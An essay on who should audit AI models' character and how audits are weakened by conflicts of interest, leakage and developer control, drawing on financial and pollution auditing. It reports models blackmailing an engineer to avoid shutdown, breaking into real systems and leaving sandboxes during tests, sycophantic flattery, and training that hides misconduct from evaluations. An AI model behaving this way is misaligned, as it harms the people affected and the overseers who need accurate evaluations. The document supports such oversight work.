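The audit came out of a training programme, not Anthropic or OpenAI, and the team set up its own tests. But its supervisors, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, are researchers at Google DeepMind, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was one of the models tested. Gemini did poorly against Anthropic's constitution, so there is no obvious sign that their tie to Google helped it.

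The audit also relied heavily on Anthropic's products. It used the company's tool Petri, and Claude played the scenarios, judged the transcripts, and helped write the tenets and compare the findings with the system cards.

Jon Kutasov of Anthropic and Bowen Baker of OpenAI gave the researchers feedback, and Kutasov suggested the comparison with the system cards. His suggestion hardly served Anthropic's interests, since the comparison exposed gaps in the company's testing. The researchers acknowledged this help, so readers can judge it.

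If the Claude reviewers favoured Claude models, they might uphold a smaller share of the flags against them. In the main results, they upheld the flags on 65 of 184 transcripts from Claude models (35%) and 64 of 126 from Gemini and GPT-5.2 (51%). Either the reviewers were lenient towards Claude models, or the other models' violations were clearer. However, the gap does not appear in the appendix, where the reviewers upheld 67% of flags for Claude models and 63% for the others.

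The team also tested models against OpenAI's Model Spec, again with Claude as investigator and judge. Sonnet 4.6 broke the specification in 5.6% of transcripts and GPT-5.2, at its medium reasoning setting, in 3.6%. This result counts against crude favouritism towards Claude models.

A subtler bias could remain. One reader of the audit suggested that Claude might not interpret its own constitution neutrally. If training has taught Claude that a certain kind of evasive answer is honest, a Claude judge may accept that answer from any model, which would favor the Claude models because they will give it most often. Another reader worried that Anthropic already trains its models with methods much like Petri. One of the researchers had asked someone at Anthropic, who thought the methods were different enough for the results to be interesting, but that reassurance came from the company being audited.

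### When the developer's own model is the judge

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) deliberately used the developer's own model as the judge. They reasoned that a model should at least satisfy its developer's specification when graded this way. The developer also can't easily object that such a judge is hostile.

The team from Stanford and Virginia Tech took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and wrote 20 test prompts for each, 2,360 in all. They tested 16 models from six developers. When each model was graded by its own judge, Anthropic's complied with 81.6% of its tests, OpenAI's with 75.9% and Google's with 64%.

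The researchers then averaged the verdicts of three judges, one from each company, and got similar scores. This is mild evidence that a developer's model does not give its own company's work much higher scores than other judges would. But the comparison would understate any bias, because the average includes the developer's own judge. If that judge scored six points higher than each of the other two, it would exceed the average by only four.

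The absolute scores also depend on how the team built the test. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts for all three specifications. The team then used GPT-4.1's answers to pick prompts ranging from easy to hard, so that the test would draw out both good and bad responses. A score of 75.9% therefore doesn't mean that an OpenAI model breaks its specification in a quarter of ordinary conversations.

Ahmed and colleagues also show how an audit can report failures that aren't failures. OpenAI's specification told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and to disclaim expertise. Judge models marked several responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. The researchers thought the judges had applied the statement literally, against its intent. The person who wrote it might have spotted the mistake at once, which is one advantage a developer's own staff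 have over outsiders. An audit that reports more violations than the developer does may be more thorough, or it may contain more errors like this one.

### Two developers test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models and later published their results simultaneously. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), the simulated scenarios covered misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation, and none of the models appeared seriously misaligned.

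OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most dimensions, according to a summary of Anthropic's half of their joint evaluation, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic reported this even though a rival has a motive to find fault. It was more critical of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests.

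Anthropic's praise for o3 is evidence against the cynical view that rivals judge each other harshly, though each company knew the other was about to publish a verdict on its models, which may have encouraged politeness. Anthropic's tests could have favored Claude if the company had used them to improve it, or OpenAI's models if it had built the tests around faults it had already seen in Claude.

The exercise doesn't show whether a rival finds more than the developer does. To allow that comparison, OpenAI would have had to run Anthropic's scenarios on its own models and publish the scores alongside Anthropic's. Both companies also switched off some safeguards for the tests, so the results don't describe the products people were using.

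### What METR concluded from withheld evidence

For its October 2026 review, which Anthropic had the power to veto, METR read the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and ran no new tests. Among other things, the report cites the company's own alignment assessment to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the main conclusion of Anthropic's report, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

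Anthropic had left some examples out of the public report. After reading them, the outside reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's staff already had the same examples, so in this case the outsiders added a more critical interpretation and were free to publish it.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In September, Anthropic had reported that METR's external testing of a newer model, Mythos 5.1, was consistent with Anthropic's own view that progress was in line with current trends. The reviews covered different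 models and questions, so they don't prove that deeper access makes outsiders more critical, but they are consistent with that.

In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public did not see more despite METR's greater access. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

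Outside review can also change what a developer writes. METR (2026) published its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report in an original and an updated version because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

### Incidents that outsiders saw first

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported troubling conduct by Claude Mythos 5 in a test of its hacking skills. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

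An outside testing partner also observed the case mentioned earlier, in which Mythos 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. Anthropic rated it as low severity. The company ran most of its evaluations of that model in-house.

Anthropic found four other incidents in its own records. In all four, Claude broke into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, including the fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

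Outsiders spotted two of these six incidents, and a third was discovered because Anthropic was preparing records for an outsider. The automated behavioral audit that produces Claude's character scores found none of the six. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the security-test incidents.

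An outside partner also helped cause some of the trouble, because it had built the tests in which all four break-ins happened. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

### Why these cases do not isolate independence

In each comparison, the outside testers differed from the developer in more than independence. The AISI incident, for example, required a live internet connection. Anthropic's behavioral audit mostly uses simulated conversations and isolated computers, where the same conduct could not have reached anyone. If AISI had used Anthropic's setup, it would have missed the incident too.

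The MATS audit is the clearest example, because the same researchers, with the same degree of independence, used two tools. With SURF, they found violations they had missed with Petri, and fabrication became the main finding.

The model's settings can also affect how many violations testers find. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 broke OpenAI's specification in 14 of 197 transcripts, twice as many as at medium effort. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance, but if it is real, one honest team could report twice the rate of another just because they chose different settings.

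Developers also usually test more than outsiders do. If a model does something alarming in one of every 1,000 sessions, an audit of 205 transcripts has about a 19% chance of catching it at least once. With the roughly 4,100 sessions in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1, the chance is about 98%. Outsiders can make up for this by searching where the developer didn't look, as the MATS researchers did when they pressed Opus 4.5 for attack code over many turns.

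Published outside audits probably also overstate how much outsiders find, because outsiders who find only what the developer has already reported have little reason to publish. The MATS researchers partly avoided this problem by listing what they had missed.

When outsiders report a problem that a developer missed, the developer can narrow down the reason by running their scenario itself. If Anthropic's staff read the 600 lines of attack code and call them a violation, the outsiders contributed a better scenario, which Anthropic's staff could have written themselves. If the staff call the code acceptable training material and outside graders disagree, the dispute is about judgement, and it matters who the graders work for. Measuring the effect of independence across a whole audit would require an experiment in which inside and outside teams tested the same model with the same scenarios, tools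 and budget.

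## Deciding who appoints, pays and can overrule the auditors

Financial auditing has struggled with conflicts of interest for much longer than AI auditing. Companies that sell shares to the public must have an outside firm check their accounts. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out that those companies hire and pay the auditors and can fire them. After a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress tightened the rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Anyone who sets up a character audit similarly has to decide who picks the auditors, who pays them, what they may test, whether they may publish, and who can set their findings aside.

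### Who picks the auditor

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act took the choice of auditor away from a company's executives. A committee of independent board members now picks the auditor, pays it and oversees its work, according to a summary of the law by PolicyRisk. The auditor's fee still comes from the company, but the auditor no longer depends on the managers whose figures it checks.

Auditors also may not check their own work. The statute, reprinted in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), restricts the other services, including bookkeeping, that an audit firm can sell to a client while auditing it. A firm that audited books it had kept would have to report its own mistakes. The US stock market regulator, the SEC (2003), issued rules under the Act that require the board committee to approve all the auditor's services in advance. The rules also limit a partner to five or seven years in a row on the same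 company's audit, depending on the partner's role. Someone who has audited a company must wait a year before becoming its chief executive or finance chief.

An AI developer could copy most of this. Writing the specification or the training data is the equivalent of bookkeeping, so nobody who did either should write audit scenarios or grade transcripts. An outside firm that advised on character training shouldn't audit the result. If the developer uses its own staff, their manager shouldn't report to the head of training or the person responsible for the launch, and a board committee could appoint that manager. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. Several of its authors work for groups that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have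 a stake in the rules.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that even honest people need these rules. Its theory of "moral seduction" holds that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Later experiments by three of the same researchers support this. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that ties to an interested party easily swayed people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed them. The forensic experts who scored offenders differently depending on who they thought had hired them fit the same pattern.

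If this is right, a code of ethics won't do much for an evaluator whose manager wants to ship the model, because the evaluator already feels objective. Nelson, a critic of the 2006 paper, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before changing the system. *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006) replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform and that the auditing industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect its income. A few years later, a field experiment in India supplied some of the missing data.

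### Who pays

Most AI developers that commission an outside test can decide whether to commission the next one, so an evaluator who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A study of credit ratings offers some evidence that this matters. It compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

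AI evaluators have few potential clients, so losing one does more financial damage. An accounting firm with 500 clients can offend one without losing much income, but an evaluator that works for four AI developers could lose a quarter of its income by offending one of them.

Some evaluators limit the funding they accept. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, asks some companies to cover its costs and does other assessments without payment. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses in its public reports whether it received funding. This removes the most obvious conflict, but a developer that dislikes a report can still choose another evaluator next time. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't choose a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors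 that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit.

### What happened when Gujarat changed both

The experiment in India tested one such alternative. In Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit an audit each year. Normally the plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were already strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

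Plants could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200. The average fee was about $480, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about $800. With fees that low, some auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four changes:

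- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900 per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
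- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with an independent measurement in both groups.

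| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Readings in the same range according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | about 0.09 too low |

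Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two. The share of readings these firms reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

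About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. It falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them were far above the limit.

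Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They think the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the higher pay without doing better work, and without random assignment, auditors subject to back-checks would still have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had its own effect, because reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But this is a comparison over time, so something else that changed in the same months could explain the rise.

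Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though the three-year limit was already in force, so a developer that still chooses and pays its auditors can't rely on rotation alone to keep their reports accurate.

### What an AI developer can take from Gujarat

Copying the full arrangement would require several qualified auditors, an outside body to assign them, and a fund that every developer pays into. None of these exists for character audits. Duflo and colleagues didn't know of any market, including financial auditing, in which someone other than the audited company hires the auditor.

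Developers could adopt back-checks much sooner. If an internal team grades 4,100 transcripts, an outside group can regrade a random sample of 820. The internal team shouldn't know in advance which transcripts will be drawn. If the internal team found violations in 3% of the sample (about 25 transcripts) and the outside group found them in 6% (about 49), the two groups could go through the disputed transcripts one at a time.

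An accuracy bonus is harder to transfer to character grading. A pollution reading can be compared with another taken by the same method at the same spot, but the only check on a grade for a trait like condescension is another grader's opinion. If a grader's pay depends on matching a second grader, the first may start to guess what the second will say. The problem in Gujarat was also mainly fabrication, which people can stop when honesty pays better. The participants in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments believed what they said, and incentives to be objective didn't remove their bias. Character grading is closer to those experiments, so a developer should rely more on cutting the grader's ties to the launch than on paying for accuracy.

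The most obvious conflict of interest for internal evaluators is a bonus that depends on releasing the model by a certain date. A developer can instead pay them for finishing the audit, whatever it finds, and keep the launch team out of their performance reviews. Evaluators who own shares in the company still gain from a successful launch, which is one reason to have outsiders check a sample of their work.

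### Who sets the scope

Even an auditor who is free to report anything may have been asked to examine the wrong thing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a developer that hires a firm to examine its safety controls within a narrow scope. The report is favourable, and customers take it as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai has an interest in the matter as the head of Schellman, which sells AI assurance services, but the concern doesn't depend on that interest.

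In a character audit, a developer could limit the scope to honesty and harmful requests, where its model does well, and leave out flattery. The auditors could then truthfully report a violation rate of 1%. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge. They observe that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

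The developer still has to be involved, because its staff know what the specification means and which parts of the product are changing. A reasonable division is for the developer to explain the specification and propose areas to test, and for the auditors to choose the scenarios and add areas of their own. The report should list anything the auditors wanted to test but couldn't, whether because they lacked time or because the developer refused.

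### Who may publish

METR let Anthropic veto its October 2026 review, but SecureBio's terms are stricter. Developers see SecureBio's public reports before publication and can flag confidential business information, but they may not redact results to hide poor performance. If SecureBio removes something, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions. When disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report alongside the company's, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary.

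A contract for a character audit could include similar terms, agreed before anyone sees a score. It could, for example, give the developer 14 days to correct factual errors and identify trade secrets. After that, the auditors would be free to publish whether or not the developer agrees with them, and the developer could add a written reply. Without a deadline, the developer could prolong its review of a critical report until the next model comes out, which would have much the same effect as a veto.

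A right to publish helps internal evaluators less than external ones, since few employees will embarrass their employer in public. It is more realistic to give internal evaluators the right to send their full report to the board committee without edits by the launch team, and to have the system card record where they disagreed with the release.

### Who can overrule the auditors

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update came to be released.

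OpenAI's update had passed the company's automated tests, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's. But some internal experts who had spent time with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the experts' impressions and began the rollout on Thursday, April 24. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

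None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its Model Spec discourages it. Testers with more independence but the same tools might not have given a clearer warning.

But OpenAI's process also gave their doubts little weight. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so a complaint about the model's personality couldn't stop the release by itself. Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was letting the results of automated and A/B tests outweigh the human testers' judgment.

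The A/B results were also weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The company's A/B tests also use those ratings as one of their measures. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well on such a test, so the results that OpenAI weighted above its testers' views were probably inflated.

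OpenAI has since promised to treat personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The company still decides when a concern is serious enough to block one. But letting any uneasy tester stop a launch would go too far, because almost every new model will seem slightly strange to someone.

A developer can leave the launch decision with executives and still make the auditors harder to ignore. If the audit lead objects to a launch, the executive who wants to go ahead should have to send the board committee a signed, written explanation before the release. The system card could then report both the objection and the explanation. In OpenAI's case, someone would have had to defend the A/B results in writing, and might have noticed that the company had trained the model partly to win users' approval.

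Auditors don't need the power to impose penalties themselves. In Gujarat they only filed reports, while the regulator could order a plant closed or have its electricity cut off. About 10% of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before the experiment, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst readings. That probably explains why the dirtiest plants cleaned up when the reports became more accurate. A more accurate character audit won't have the same effect if a bad score has no consequences.

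### Whether the current rules cover character

Two new sets of rules in the US will soon bring outside auditors into AI companies. The first is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions plans for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

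The Accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until December 31, 2026 to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are supposed to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

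Desai complains that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece by another professional auditor, also asks for rules, partly because they would protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals who cut corners. Both writers have a stake in this, since stricter qualifications would favour established audit firms. But undercutting can ruin an audit market, as it did in Gujarat, where auditors charged less than the work should have cost.

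Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor, and the annual audits become mandatory on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) states that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

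Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, the developer still picks and pays the auditor, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat. But neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but it has to explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. These publication rules give the public more than METR's agreement with Anthropic did.

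Neither set of rules requires a character audit. None of the Accord's dated commitments mentions character, though a company could ask its auditor to include it. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complied with the law's safety requirements, including its own plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, crimes committed without human oversight or a model escaping control. The California and New York laws on advanced AI are similarly narrow, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois law could cover a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but it almost certainly would not cover the sycophantic GPT-4o.

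Brundage and colleagues propose a wider scope that includes unintended behaviour and social harms such as addiction to AI, which would cover sycophancy. Other state laws may affect character audits indirectly. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that California has created a registry of AI auditors and will ban unregistered people from offering or conducting AI audits. It adds that Virginia is studying a licensing system. Depending on how California defines an audit, a university group that tests a model's character might have to register.

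### What outsiders don't know, and how long they take

The best argument for keeping audits in-house is that outsiders know less, which can lead to mistakes like the CPR verdicts. Duflo and colleagues accept that this limits their reform. They suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as in accounting. Sarbanes-Oxley makes a similar compromise by rotating the partners but letting the audit firm stay. Three former SEC chairmen argued for replacing the whole firm periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. For an AI developer, this suggests keeping the same outside auditor for several models but changing the person in charge.

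Time is a bigger problem. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If an outside audit took six weeks, auditing each update before release would add 30 weeks of waiting a year. An annual audit would leave long gaps, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Cost matters too. Desai says a demanding system could price out small developers, and that expectations should match the risk.

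A developer can reduce the delay by dividing the work. Its own evaluators, under a separate manager, can audit every update, while outsiders regrade a random fifth of the transcripts and run a full audit once or twice a year. Regrading would catch lenient graders but not scenarios the internal team failed to write, so the outsiders should also run a small set of their own scenarios on every update.

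## Keeping audit scenarios away from the people who train the model

Audit scenarios lose much of their value once the people who train the model know what is in them. Security testing has a similar problem. Banks and other companies hire red teams to attack their computer systems as a real intruder would, but staff who know an attack is coming can prepare for it. European financial regulators have written detailed rules on who may know about such a test.

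### Who knows about a red-team test

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes how to run these tests. A conventional penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. In a TIBER-EU test, the red team attacks the live systems behind a firm's most important business and may also try to trick its staff. The table lists the groups involved and their closest equivalents in a character audit.

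| Group | Job | Knows in advance? | Equivalent in a character audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue team | Defends the firm | No | The staff who train the model |
| Control team | Manages the test from inside the firm | Yes | The audit lead and a few colleagues |
| Threat intelligence provider | Researches likely attackers and proposes scenarios | Yes | The scenario writers |
| Red team | Carries out the attack | Yes | The investigator |
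| Test manager | Checks for a public authority that everyone follows the rules | Yes | None yet, though a board committee could do part of the job |

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) makes similar rules binding on the financial firms that regulators select for testing. The European Commission reasons that security staff who knew about a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. It doesn't estimate how large this effect is. Only the control team, the firm's board, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority may know about the test, and the control team should be as small as possible. Under TIBER-EU, the test manager can invalidate a test if someone compromises its secrecy.

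The rules also separate the intelligence staff, who propose the scenarios, from the red team, which carries them out. If both work for the same company, the intelligence staff must not report to the red team. The head of the control team picks at least three of the proposed scenarios, and the red team then has at least 12 weeks to attack. The red team reports every week to the control team and the test manager, while the blue team is told nothing.

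Trainers expect an audit of every major model, so an AI developer can keep only the audit's contents secret from them. It has a stronger reason to do so than a bank has. A bank employee who hears about a test will probably watch everything more closely for a few weeks, but a trainer who knows the scenarios can build them into the model's training, as in the earlier example of the 300 dialogues about doctored accounts.

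### When the testers may be employees

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected firms to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years. Firms may use their own staff as testers if a regulator approves, confirms that they have enough resources and ensures they avoid conflicts of interest. Even then, the threat intelligence provider must be external. Firms that use internal testers must also hire external ones "every three tests", which Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, interprets in its *DORA* guidance as every third test. Banks that EU supervisors class as significant may use only external testers.

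The Commission adds that an internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, who must all have worked for the firm or its group for the past 12 months. The firm must disclose in its reports that it used internal testers. The ECB allows internal testers only in exceptional cases, partly because they already know what the firm can detect. It recommends that an experienced outside test manager join them. Internal auditors of a model's character have a similar advantage. If they know what the training covered, they can look for gaps, but they may also write scenarios much like those used in training.

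The US standards agency NIST defines independence more broadly. Its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describes an independent penetration tester as free from actual or perceived conflicts of interest in the development, operation or management of the target system. An evaluator who reports to the head of training would not meet this definition. NIST lets each organisation decide how much independence its testers need, based on a risk assessment.

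NIST's definition allows testers to know the system, and its standard method for a penetration test begins with an analysis based on full knowledge of the target. A character audit can likewise let the auditors read the training data while hiding the scenarios from the trainers.

### What happened when Anthropic trained on scenarios like its test

The best evidence on leakage in character training comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to fix this. They measured the results with three honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone in the first, sabotage research in the second, and frame someone for a crime in the third. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an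 average of 22% of runs.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios very similar to those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and used about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. This training reduced the misconduct rate only to 15%.

Training on answers with better reasoning helped much more. While generating new transcripts, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about its uncertainty, then removed those instructions before training. The resulting answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation rather than just ignore the temptation. The most effective instructions cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such transcripts cut it to about 1%.

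In another dataset, the user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. In one conversation, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but says that people at the company should choose the limit. Training on this dataset produced equally good results on the honeypots with about a twenty-eighth of the data.

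| Extra training data for Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misconduct on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour and better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, at larger scale | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |

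The last two models have almost the same honeypot score, so someone who saw only those results would think them equally well behaved, but they differed on a broader audit. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misconduct on automated audits that the researchers had kept out of training. The model trained on advice had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's alignment assessment. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on such a test risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

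Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had some training on these synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because the newer models also differed in other ways.

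The researchers created the leak on purpose, so their results show how much harm leakage can do but not how common it is. The work also comes from one company, mostly used its small and medium-sized models, and did not test separate teams. The same researchers knew the honeypots well and still found a kind of training that worked more widely. They could tell because they had other audits that they had not trained on. A small developer that can't separate its staff can still keep some audits out of training.

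### What separation cannot stop

Even if a developer separates its teams and nobody on the training side ever sees an audit scenario, both teams can still produce much the same scenarios because they start from the same specification. To create the advice data, Anthropic's researchers had Claude list principles from the constitution that were relevant to the problem, then invent situations to test the model's belief in each one. The outside researchers who split the constitution into 205 tenets created their audit in much the same way. A passage on honesty could easily lead a trainer and an auditor to write the same scenario about a business owner with false accounts.

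The overlap will probably be greater if both teams also use the same AI model to write scenarios, because a model tends to repeat the same patterns. Anthropic's researchers noticed that Claude's invented users too often introduced themselves by name and gave more background than a real person would. When they had Claude write documents about the constitution, they told it to avoid seven common names. The first on the list was Chen, and a character in Anthropic's blackmail test is called David Chen. Auditors can reduce this overlap by writing scenarios by hand, as Anthropic mostly does for its behavioral audit, by using another company's model, or by starting from real complaints.

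Trainers can also learn about audit scenarios from published results. If a system card describes how a model lied to suppliers in a business simulation, every trainer who reads it learns what to work on next. The description can also end up in future models' training data. For their experiments, Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining ended before the blackmail test was published, so the pretraining data could not have included descriptions of it. Developers should still publish failures, because outsiders need the information, but they should stop treating a scenario as held out once they have described it publicly.

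### How repeated use wears out a test

A held-out test can also become less reliable when a team uses its scores to choose between versions of a model, even if no one sees the scenarios. Suppose ten candidates all have a true violation rate of 5%. The team tests each one on 200 held-out scenarios and keeps the one with the fewest violations.

- The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in each measured rate, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points.
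- If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the luckiest of ten results will on average be 1.54 standard errors better than the truth.
- The winner's score will therefore look about 1.54 × 1.5, or 2.3 points, better than it should. Its measured violation rate will be about 2.7%.

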